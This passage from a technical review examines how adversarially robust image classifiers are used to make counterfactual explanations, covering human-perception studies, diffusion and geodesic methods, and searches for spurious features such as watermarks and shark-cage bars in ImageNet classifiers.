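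A budget of 30 allows an average change of about 20 brightness levels per colour value. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of length 30 do not affect people's answers. When the search only had to move the network away from the correct class, about 90% of people's answers at this budget no longer matched the original photograph. Most of these pictures were therefore not adversarial examples, which by the earlier definition leave a human observer's answer unchanged.

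People partly agreed with the networks. Their answers changed as often as those of a second network of the same type only when the image changes were about twice as large. At some budgets, therefore, a robust network switches class but most people do not. A counterfactual made at such a budget would show a person little, however high the network's confidence.

Changes guided by the network trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective, but raising the budget from 3 to 10 did not help. The network trained at 10 needed slightly larger changes than the one trained at 3 (size 11 instead of 9) before more than 10% of the answers matched the target. This fits Srinivas and Bordt's finding that alignment peaks at moderate robustness. Changes guided by networks trained against l-infinity attacks were also significantly less effective than those guided by networks trained against l2 attacks.

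The search worked from unfamiliar starting points too. Participants chose the target in 51% of cases when the search started from pictures of the same nine classes taken from other sources, 55% when it started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from uniform noise. A classifier that never trained on outliers can therefore still add recognisable features to them. The result for noise is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to pick one of the nine classes and noise contains no other object that could compete with a vague dog-like shape. Gaziv and colleagues note that for some classes the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing. They also did not measure whether the network's confidence rose in step with what people saw, which RATIO's outlier term is meant to ensure.

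### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Gaziv's experiment tested the features to which a robust network responds, while *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the differences that a network ignores. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph at a chosen layer, then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. Later layers therefore respond to the metamer and the photograph in nearly the same way, and the network gives both the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

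In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For ten ordinary networks, people's recognition of the metamers declined from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, were no easier to recognize.

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in all five robust networks that Feather and colleagues tested first, but training with random changes of the same size did not. The result of Kaur and colleagues on noise is compatible with this, since their weakest noise has a typical length of about 97 on a picture of this size, while a common adversarial budget is 3. Suppressing fine-grained static does not account for all of the benefit. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness requirement to the search, an ordinary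 network's metamers became easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network.

Even so, people could not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any robust network. The test was also lenient, because people can often guess the right one of 16 categories from a badly distorted picture. Salvatore and colleagues' samples from robust CIFAR-10 networks mostly looked like noise too.

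A network's robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 (p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One filtered its signals to avoid distortion when it reduced their resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the filtered network's metamers much more often. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers recognisable. *MAME*, which uses feedback from human observers to search for metamers, also says that significant divergences between people and networks have been widely reported.

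Gaziv's experiment is closer than Feather's to how people would use counterfactuals, because its search starts from a photograph and changes it by a limited amount. Feather's experiment shows why a good counterfactual is weak evidence that the classifier processes images the way people do.

### Realism and size of the change

In two studies, the group that developed RATIO asked people to rate counterfactuals directly. Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 volunteers the l1, l1.5 and l2 counterfactuals for 94 target images. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) showed 20 volunteers 44 cases, each with counterfactuals from three methods. One was the l1.5 search, and the other two used the classifier to guide a diffusion model. Both studies used the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Boreiko and colleagues had briefly fine-tuned against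 several kinds of attack.

For each case, participants marked which pictures were realistic, which showed meaningful features of the target class, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. They could choose any number of pictures, or none, for each property.

| Study | Counterfactuals | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues | l1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
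| | l1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| | l2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |
| Augustin and colleagues | l1.5 | 24.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| | Their diffusion method | 34.7% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| | Blended Diffusion, an earlier method | 52.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |

In Boreiko's study, the l1.5 changes scored higher than the l2 changes on subtlety (p = 0.00005) and, more narrowly, on realism (p = 0.02), while the two scored about the same on meaningful features. The p-value for realism is only a rough guide because the test treats all the ratings as independent, although the same 18 people rated the same pictures.

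People called fewer than four in ten of the l1.5 and l2 pictures realistic, and saw no meaningful features of the target class in more than a third of them. This is less encouraging than Gaziv's 60% might suggest, because these participants knew the target class and only had to say whether they could see it. However, many of the changes were between similar ImageNet classes, such as from a hummingbird to a brambling, which made the task harder. Neither study included counterfactuals from an ordinary classifier, so we can't tell from the ratings how much robust training contributed.

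The ratings also depend on the set-up. The l1.5 pictures scored much lower on realism and meaningful features in the study by Augustin and colleagues than in Boreiko's work, though the classifier was the same. The Augustin study used an l1.5 budget of 150, three times the standard ImageNet budget in Boreiko's work, and larger budgets often produce more artefacts. The participants and pictures also differed, and people may have judged each picture partly against the others beside it.

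People rated Blended Diffusion's images the most realistic but the least meaningful, so realism alone is a poor standard. In one case, the method was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, but it left the photograph almost unchanged. The result looked realistic to 80% of participants, but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla. Blended Diffusion had the worst Fréchet distance, at 27.9, compared with 17.6 for the new diffusion method and 25.6 for l1.5. The rankings differ because this version of the distance compared the pictures with real photographs of the target classes, so an unchanged siamang counted against the method, whereas participants rating realism judged only whether a picture looked real.

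All the participants were machine-learning researchers, though none worked on visual counterfactuals. The researchers who ran the studies had designed some of the methods. Later work in this line moved away from robust classifiers. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a generator that needs no robust classifier and reports more realistic pictures than the 2022 diffusion method, so ratings of its pictures would not be evidence about robust gradients.

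### Experts and retinal images

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025) tested the realism of counterfactuals with specialists. The classifiers look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The counterfactuals add signs of the disease to a healthy eye or remove them from a diseased one. The study compared a diffusion method, guided jointly by an ordinary and a robust classifier, with a sparse method that follows classifier gradients without a generative model.

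Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images viewed three pictures at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds before picking the generated one. They were right in 36.3% of the trials with diffusion counterfactuals, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With sparse counterfactuals, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. The sparse method left visible traces, such as waves around the damaged spots and artificial lines in eyes that were supposed to look healthy.

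Specialists could easily tell that pictures made directly from classifier gradients were artificial, and most of the realism came from the generator. Even the diffusion method did less well on optical coherence tomography scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. Experts identified the generated scans more often than expected by chance.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists to decide whether the eyes in 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. If the generated changes were medically meaningless, the doctors should have done worse on the generated photographs. They graded 81% of the real and 78% of the generated photographs correctly. A grade for a generated photograph counted as correct if it matched the class the photograph was generated to show.

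The difference is small, but the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of picture are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of a correct answer on generated pictures versus real photographs runs from 0.41 to 1.65. If the doctors' accuracy on real photographs is 81%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 64% to 88% on generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues had also chosen only generated pictures that more than five participants in the earlier test had taken for real, so the result applies to the most convincing counterfactuals. One of the five ophthalmologists was also an author.

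This is an expert version of Gaziv's test, because it shows that doctors see the intended condition in the pictures. It does not show that the pictures help anyone understand the classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using the pictures to train doctors and educate patients, for which they must show the disease accurately. To explain the classifier, the pictures must accurately show what it relies on, even when that has nothing to do with the disease.

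### Whether counterfactuals help people predict a classifier

There is little evidence that image counterfactuals help with this, for any kind of classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of user tests on images, since most studies of counterfactuals use tables of data. One test had 26 participants and compared no explanation with two kinds of highlighted image region, one of which marked the features that would change the class, such as the colour of a bird's beak. Another used hand-drawn sketches from QuickDraw and found benefits from explanations, but these "did not extend to the counterfactual-based comparative explanations". Neither study used pictures made by following a robust classifier's gradient, so such pictures may still help, but the second study shows that an explanation doesn't always help just because it is a counterfactual.

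A suitable test would have to focus on the classifier's mistakes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2020 comparison was 90.8% accurate, so a person who ignored every explanation and named the object in each picture would predict its answer correctly about 91% of the time. Only the remaining 9% of pictures leave much room for an explanation to help. One group of participants could study some of the classifier's decisions with counterfactuals, while another group studied the same decisions without them. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers on new pictures, many of them chosen because the classifier gets them wrong.

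A third group could see counterfactuals from a RATIO classifier with similar robustness and accuracy, which would also test the outlier term. House numbers would suit this test because they showed the clearest difference between RATIO and adversarial training alone in the 2020 panels.

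## Using a robust classifier to explain an ordinary one

Most classifiers in use were not adversarially trained, partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9% for the robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned, and 87.8% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-L. The ConvNeXt-L has fourteen times as many parameters, so robustness doesn't account for the whole gap, but few people would deploy the less accurate network just to get better explanations.

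The ConvNeXt's own gradient looks like noise, and a counterfactual from the robust network explains only that network. Several methods therefore use a robust classifier to help explain the ordinary one.

A generator alone does not solve the problem. In 2022, Augustin and colleagues used an ordinary Swin transformer to guide a diffusion model in editing a photograph of a ladybird towards the class "weevil". The classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 99%, but the picture hardly changed.

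### A diffusion model guided by two classifiers

Their solution was to add a robust classifier. The method first adds noise to the photograph, up to the halfway point of a 200-step diffusion process. This hides fine detail but keeps the rough layout. The diffusion model then removes the noise over the remaining 100 steps, each of which goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture, and subtracting this noise gives an estimate of the finished picture.
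2. The ordinary classifier and the robust one both label the estimate, and each supplies a gradient that raises its probability for the target class.
3. The cone projection merges the two gradients into one direction close to the ordinary classifier's.
4. Another gradient points back towards the original photograph, with distance measured as the sum of absolute pixel changes.
5. The method shifts the diffusion model's next prediction along a weighted sum of these two directions, and draws a slightly less noisy picture around it.

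The classifiers label the estimate because an ordinary classifier was not trained on noisy pictures. When Väth and colleagues supplied the noisy picture instead, the ConvNeXt assigned 37% of its counterfactuals to the target class, down from 95%.

The method rescales both directions to length 1, then adds them with a weight of 0.1 for the class direction and 0.15 for the distance. These two weights worked across pictures and classifiers, whereas Blended Diffusion needed different settings for each picture. The rescaling also means that a classifier with a weak or meaningless gradient influences the picture as strongly as any other.

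The cone projection works as follows. Let $v$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust one's. If they are at most 30° apart, the method uses $w$. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the nearest edge of a cone of 30° around $v$:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ \,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2} + \sin 30^\circ \,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}, \qquad g = \langle u, w\rangle\, u$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the ordinary gradient $v$ is (1, 0) and the robust gradient $w$ is (0.28, 0.96). They are 74° apart, so the projection applies. The edge direction $u$ is (0.87, 0.50) and its inner product with $w$ is 0.72, so the projected gradient is (0.63, 0.36). Rescaling it gives $u$ again.

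A small step along this direction raises the ordinary classifier's log-probability by 87% of what an equally long step along its own gradient would achieve. It raises the robust classifier's by 72% of the maximum, compared with 28% for a step along the ordinary classifier's gradient. Augustin and colleagues write that the projected gradient always raises the ordinary classifier's score. By their formula, this is false when the two gradients are more than 120° apart, because the inner product is then negative, though such opposed gradients are probably rare.

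They chose 30° after trying angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the pictures often showed no features of the target class, but at 30° or more, all of them showed some. The angle sets how much of the direction comes from the robust classifier, whose share of the squared length is 7% at 15° and 25% at 30°.

With the cone projection, an image of a ringlet butterfly changed into a monarch reached 98% confidence on the Swin transformer, compared with 47% without it. Images for a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet also showed recognisable changes, such as new roofs and towers when the target was a church or a stupa. But these are selected examples. Augustin and colleagues' user ratings and Fréchet distances come from the robust ResNet-50, which doesn't need the projection, so they don't measure how well the method works on ordinary classifiers.

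### Robust guidance for generating pictures

Robust gradients can also guide image generation when there is no classifier decision to explain. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2023) adversarially trained a classifier on images at every noise level and used its gradient to guide a diffusion model towards a chosen ImageNet class. They reported that the resulting images scored better on several measures and that human raters preferred them.

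*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to correct a generator's mistakes. The generator is a flow model, which turns noise into a picture in a fixed series of steps. Running it backwards from real photographs produces intermediate pictures that, in principle, lead exactly back to real photographs. The intermediate pictures in ordinary generation are slightly different. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart, and its gradient nudges the generator's pictures towards the kind that leads to a real photograph.

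On CIFAR-10, one such nudge improved the Fréchet distance from 4.34 to 3.57, and five improved it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and further nudges helped only sometimes. A correction network trained to remove noise did slightly better than the classifier, reaching 3.45 with one nudge, and Bojan and colleagues used only that network on larger images. Robust gradients are useful for generation, but other networks can provide similar improvements.

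The network a feature comes from matters a great deal for explanations, but it doesn't matter in this setting as long as the picture is good.

### A distance taken from robust features

A robust classifier can also supply a distance instead of a direction. Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (Zaher et al., 2026) uses such a distance to search among the pictures that a StyleGAN generator can produce. The generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture, and an encoder finds the code for a given photograph. Earlier methods of this type start from the photograph's code and adjust it until the predicted class changes. Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics instead lays out a path of codes, $z_0$ to $z_T$, from the photograph to a picture of the target class, and shortens that path.

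They measure the path with the internal features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is not the classifier they explain. If $h_k(x)$ is the network's response to picture $x$ at layer $k$, the path has the energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

The weight $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer, and $\delta t$ is $1/T$. Squaring the changes favours even steps. If ten steps each change the features by 1, the squares add up to 10, but if a single step changes them by 10, the sum is 100. The path with the lowest energy is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space.

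To turn a cat into a dog, the first phase of the search takes a real photograph of a dog as the far end of the path and adjusts only the codes in between, for 200 steps. The second phase frees the far end and adds the loss of the ordinary classifier, to keep its prediction at "dog". The weight of this loss starts at 0.0001. Every 50 steps, the method multiplies the weight by five and moves the far end to the point on the path that is closest to the cat and still counts as a dog. After 300 steps, the far end is the counterfactual.

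Zaher and colleagues say that this distance heavily penalizes adversarial changes. But their formula implies the opposite for static that doesn't affect the robust features, since a change that leaves every $h_k$ the same adds nothing to the energy. The search more likely avoids such static because it starts from a real dog and can only produce pictures the generator can make. The choice of dog matters little. In 15 runs per cat with different dogs, the counterfactuals differed from each other about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

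The experiments used photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals (AFHQ), 70,000 human faces (FFHQ) and healthy and diseased leaves (PlantVillage). The classifiers were mostly ordinary VGG-19 networks with two classes. Zaher and colleagues compared four earlier ways of searching the latent space:

| Method | Distance it relies on | FID | FID with robust features | Semantic margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
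| REVISE | Pixel distance | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD | None | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | Path geometry from pixels | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | Path geometry from an ordinary classifier's features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics | Path geometry from robust features | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

These figures are for the animal photographs. The semantic margin is positive if a picture is closer to training pictures of the target class than to those of other classes, measured using the features of a separate robust network.

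All five methods nearly always changed the classifier's answer, so a changed label is weak evidence of a good result. Among the earlier methods, REVISE stayed close to the original in pixels and changed the label without meaningfully changing the animal. VSGD produced implausible pictures, such as an unnaturally long face and a leaf with an extra spike. RSGD and RSGD-C produced plausible pictures, but these often fooled the classifier while still showing the original class. When they did show the target class, the pose and structure could be quite different from the original's.

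The choice of distance also affects the evaluation. On the animal photographs, REVISE's images were closer to the originals than the new method's in Euclidean pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14), but much further away in a distance based on robust features (2.70 against 0.31).

These results call for some caution because the largest gains are on measures built from robust features, which resemble what the method minimises, and no human raters judged the pictures. Zaher and colleagues also had to write their own version of RSGD, because its designers had not released their code and had built it for simpler data. The semantic margin of 0.74 is uncertain too, since another of their tables gives 0.42 for what appears to be the same default setting. Even 0.42 is well ahead of the other methods, and the new method also leads on the standard Fréchet distance.

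Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, explain a classifier without using a robust classifier or a generator. They search for an adversarial change but limit it by a perceptual distance, which counts changes in a network's internal responses as well as in the pixels. The resulting changes concentrate on the object rather than the background, but they are too small to see. They serve as a map of the regions that matter to the classifier, and Elliott and colleagues tested, for instance, how well they locate objects. Because the method uses no second classifier, the map can't include features introduced by one, but it also can't show which visual features, such as antlers, the classifier associates with a deer.

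### Whose features the picture shows

If the diffusion method adds antlers to a horse, they might come from the ordinary classifier, the robust classifier or the diffusion model. The diffusion model affects how the antlers look, but it is the least likely source of the change in class because it was trained without labels. The robust classifier is a more likely source, since the ordinary classifier's gradient hardly changes the picture by itself.

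*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports the angle between the two classifiers' gradients for 100 pictures over 100 steps each. The angle was more than 60° in 97.73% of cases, and the study concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone. With angles this large, the method almost always uses the edge of the cone, so a quarter of the squared length nearly always comes from the robust classifier. The angles do not show how much of the visible change that quarter causes. Large angles are also expected, because two unrelated directions in a space of nearly 200,000 colour values would be almost exactly 90° apart.

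Augustin and colleagues checked this by combining each of three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones. For a given ordinary classifier, changing the robust classifier altered the pictures only about as much as changing the random seed did. The pictures therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of one robust network, but they could still depend on features that all three share. All three had been fine-tuned to withstand the same kinds of attack, so they may well have learned similar features.

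In a more telling test, Väth and colleagues applied the method to an AlexNet with random weights, which has no learned features to explain. They then used other trained classifiers to judge whether the resulting pictures showed the target class. Each figure below is based on 300 photographs, each changed towards a similar class, such as from a cheetah to a leopard. The ranges cover the results from the different judging classifiers.

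| Classifier explained | It accepts the picture, with cone | It accepts the picture, without cone | Others see the target class, with cone | Others see the target class, without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

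The untrained network never assigned its own counterfactuals to the target class, yet other classifiers assigned about a fifth of them to that class. Without the cone, they assigned almost none to it. The robust classifier was therefore adding features of the target class that were unrelated to the network being explained. Rescaling the gradients makes this easier, because it gives the untrained network's random gradient the same weight as a trained network's gradient.

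The same table shows that the ordinary classifier contributes. The Swin transformer assigned the target class to 54% of the ConvNeXt's pictures made with the cone, 20% of those made without it, and 14% of the untrained network's pictures made with the cone. The combination did better than either part alone, so the ConvNeXt's gradient must carry information that the robust classifier makes visible. But the Swin transformer resembles the ConvNeXt in accuracy and training data and may respond to some of the same invisible patterns. The robust ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 28% of the ConvNeXt's pictures and 21% of the untrained network's, a much smaller difference.

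The counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith" are further evidence that the ordinary classifier influences the result. The robust ResNet-50's counterfactuals for this apple contained text, but those for the Swin transformer and the ConvNeXt did not, even though the same robust network helped make them.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of the untrained network's pictures, but it would not help with a trained classifier. A trained classifier may accept a picture because of invisible changes, while the visible antlers come from the robust network. A better control would be to repeat the search with an untrained network in place of the ordinary classifier. Antlers that appear in both pictures are no evidence about the ordinary classifier. The retinal counterfactuals that ophthalmologists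 judged in 2025 need the same control, because an ordinary and a robust classifier guided them jointly.

In the geodesic method, the ordinary classifier has even less influence over what appears. The generator determines which pictures are possible, the robust features determine the path between the cat and the dog, and the classifier mainly determines how close to the cat the path can end. If the classifier told cats from dogs by their ears alone, the path would still change the muzzle and the fur, because real dogs differ from cats in these ways too, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier uses all three. Zaher and colleagues did not test a classifier with a known peculiarity of this kind. One of their scores does involve the classifier's internal response, dividing the rise in the target logit by the change in that response. Their method scored 0.43 and the best earlier one 0.25,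 so its changes at least raise the logit more for a given change in the response.

Dual Adversarial Training, like RATIO, avoids the question by using one network for both the decision and the explanation. Zaher and colleagues' results suggest how much a robust classifier can do without a second network. When they searched the latent space without using a distance, the Fréchet distance was 25.4 for an ordinary classifier and 13.2 for a robust one, though their own method reached 8.5 with an ordinary classifier.

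Using one network for both classification and explanation can lower accuracy. The ConvNeXt-L that Yin and colleagues trained with their method was 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary ConvNeXt-L in Väth's comparison, though the ordinary one had also trained on a larger photograph collection. This approach also explains only a possible replacement for the classifier someone already has, not the existing classifier itself.

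The problem is smaller with a single network, but it remains. The logit gradient that Dual Adversarial Training follows also makes the picture more realistic, so it can add a feature that does not affect the choice between "horse" and "deer".

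## Finding faults in classifiers with counterfactuals

When one robust network both makes the decision and supplies the gradient, an unexpected object in a counterfactual may point to a fault in that network. In 2020, Augustin and colleagues altered an outlier photograph to raise the "fish" score of RATIO classifiers trained on Restricted ImageNet, and a human appeared. Their explanation was that training photographs of fish often show the angler holding the catch.

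They listed the picture among their failure cases because it did not show a fish. It was more successful as an explanation, because it apparently showed that the classifiers had learned to associate people with fish. They did not test this. One test would be to give the classifiers photographs of anglers without fish.

The association survived RATIO's outlier term even though the outliers included clothing such as cardigans and jerseys, and many of them must have shown people. This may be because a person holding up a catch looks different from a person modelling a cardigan, or because the attack on large outliers was too weak.

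In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues found human fingers and faces in counterfactuals for "tench", a fish popular with anglers. They described the link between such fish and people as well known, but they also found two faults that they did not present as known.

### Watermarks and shark cages

While making l1.5 counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", Boreiko and colleagues kept seeing marks that looked like text. Almost none of the training photographs of this apple contain text, so they suspected watermarks. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 photographs, 53 of them from the stock-photo agency iStockphoto. They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs and compared the precision of three classifiers, meaning the share of photographs labelled "Granny Smith" that show one.

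| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with watermark | Precision | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The watermark misled the ordinary classifiers too, including the EfficientNet, which had also been trained on a much larger photograph collection. The counterfactuals raised the suspicion, but the evidence came from the training photographs and the watermark test.

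The drop in precision makes the fault look more common than it was. The percentages fit a test set of about 30,000 photographs, 30 of them Granny Smiths. If the set was that size, the watermark raised the number of other pictures that the ordinary ResNet-50 labelled "Granny Smith" from 3 to 22, so most of the model's 14-point loss in accuracy must have come from other mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the lines in the watermark resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". The test therefore exposed a larger weakness than the counterfactuals had suggested.

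The second fault was that the classifier had learned to associate white sharks with the bars of diving cages. When the search changed a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when the target was "white shark", only a grid appeared. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. Boreiko and colleagues note that the counterfactuals revealed this fault without any photograph of a white shark. A map highlighting the important parts of the reef photograph could not have done so, because the reef had no cage to highlight. However, they did not repeat the watermark experiment with cages, so it is less clear how much the bars influence ordinary classifiers.

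### A search through all of ImageNet

Boreiko and colleagues found these faults by noticing odd pictures, and they suggested a more automatic search as future work. A group including some of the same researchers carried out such a search in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022). They looked for harmful spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class even when the object itself is missing. For example, classifiers label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when there is no bird. Such mistakes can go unnoticed because the test photographs, like the training ones, may not include empty feeders. The classifiers are also confident in these answers, so a system that sends only low-confidence pictures to a person for checking would miss them.

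The search uses the robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues had fine-tuned. The last layer of this network calculates each logit as a weighted sum of 2,048 internal features plus a constant. For class $k$, let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of the 2,048 weighted features of picture $x$, and $\bar\psi_k$ its average over the training photographs of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which this list varies most across those photographs. The logit then splits into one contribution per direction:

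$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = s_l \; v_l^\top \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

The factor $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$.

Suppose the "hummingbird" logit is the sum of two weighted features, one for the bird and one for the feeder, which are also the principal directions. The features average 4 and 1 over the training photographs, and the bias term is 0. In a photograph of an empty feeder, the features are 0 and 5. Relative to the averages, the bird feature contributes −4 and the feeder feature +4, and adding the averages back gives a logit of 5. A photograph of a bird without a feeder, with values of 5 and 0, also has a logit of 5, so the logit does not distinguish the two photographs.

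For each class, the method takes the 128 directions with the largest variance and generates a picture for each direction. It starts from a plain grey image and maximises $\alpha_l$ with 200 steps of projected gradient descent and an l2 budget of 30. It keeps the ten pictures for which the classifier's confidence in the class is highest. These are not strictly counterfactuals, since the search does not start from a photograph and raises only one part of a logit. But like counterfactuals, they depend on the classifier being robust, because an ordinary network would produce noise. Since the search starts from grey, any feeder in a picture comes from the classifier.

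A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated picture next to the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, along with heat maps of the areas that mattered. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if three conditions held:

- The generated picture mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class.
- The five photographs consistently showed the same object.
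- The heat maps were mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and produced 337 candidates. A second person then checked them, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The generated pictures were only part of the evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues say the directions and the training photographs would in principle be enough to find spurious features, and that the pictures help people judge how harmful the features are. Comparing labellers who have the generated pictures with labellers who don't could show how much the robust gradient adds.

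### Whether ordinary classifiers share the faults

To check their findings on real pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$. For each feature, they examined the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust classifier had assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the class object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", whose spurious feature is graffiti. Some pictures showed bees on a feeder, which all four classifiers labelled "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because the researchers kept only pictures on which the classifiers agreed, the examples show that ordinary classifiers share some of the faults, but not how often they do.

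They therefore built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. The selection was less strict, since only two of the four classifiers had to make the mistake for a photograph to be included. The score is an AUC, as in the outlier tests. It is the chance that a random test photograph of, say, a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1.

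| Classifier | Trained on a larger collection first | Accuracy | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | No | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from an earlier search | No | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | No | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | No | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
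| ViT-B | Yes | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The spurious features misled all the classifiers, especially the robust ones. The photographs were selected using the first robust network's features, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second robust network played no part in the selection and scored almost as badly. Robust classifiers may rely more on visible surroundings because adversarial training removes many of the subtle patterns that ordinary classifiers use. They are also less accurate, which alone can lower the score. In either case, a robust classifier may depend on a feeder or a flag more than an ordinary one does, so using it to find an ordinary classifier's faults may overstate them.

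The larger collection has 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it helped considerably, probably because the networks learned to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds. Giving an object its own class is not always enough, though, since "flagpole" remained strongly affected even after training with a class for flags.

The correction, called SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the directions that people marked as spurious:

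$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of spurious directions for class $k$. In the example, the logit falls from 5 to 1 for the empty feeder and stays at 5 for the bird without a feeder. For a photograph with both, it falls from 10 to 6, which is still the highest of the three.

SpuFix can also be applied to an ordinary classifier without new labels or retraining. For each spurious direction, it finds the direction in the ordinary network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the training photographs of the class. The accuracy of the large ordinary classifiers changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the improvement was also small. For the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, the correction closed about 8% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 36% for the robust network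 used in the search. An ordinary classifier may represent the feeder in several directions, and SpuFix removes only the one that best matches the robust network's.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how many faults a search misses only if they already know what is wrong with the classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an ordinary ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of the training photographs. Each fault links a visible trigger to a wrong class.

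| Trigger | Example | Training photographs altered or relabelled | Test photographs with the trigger that got the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
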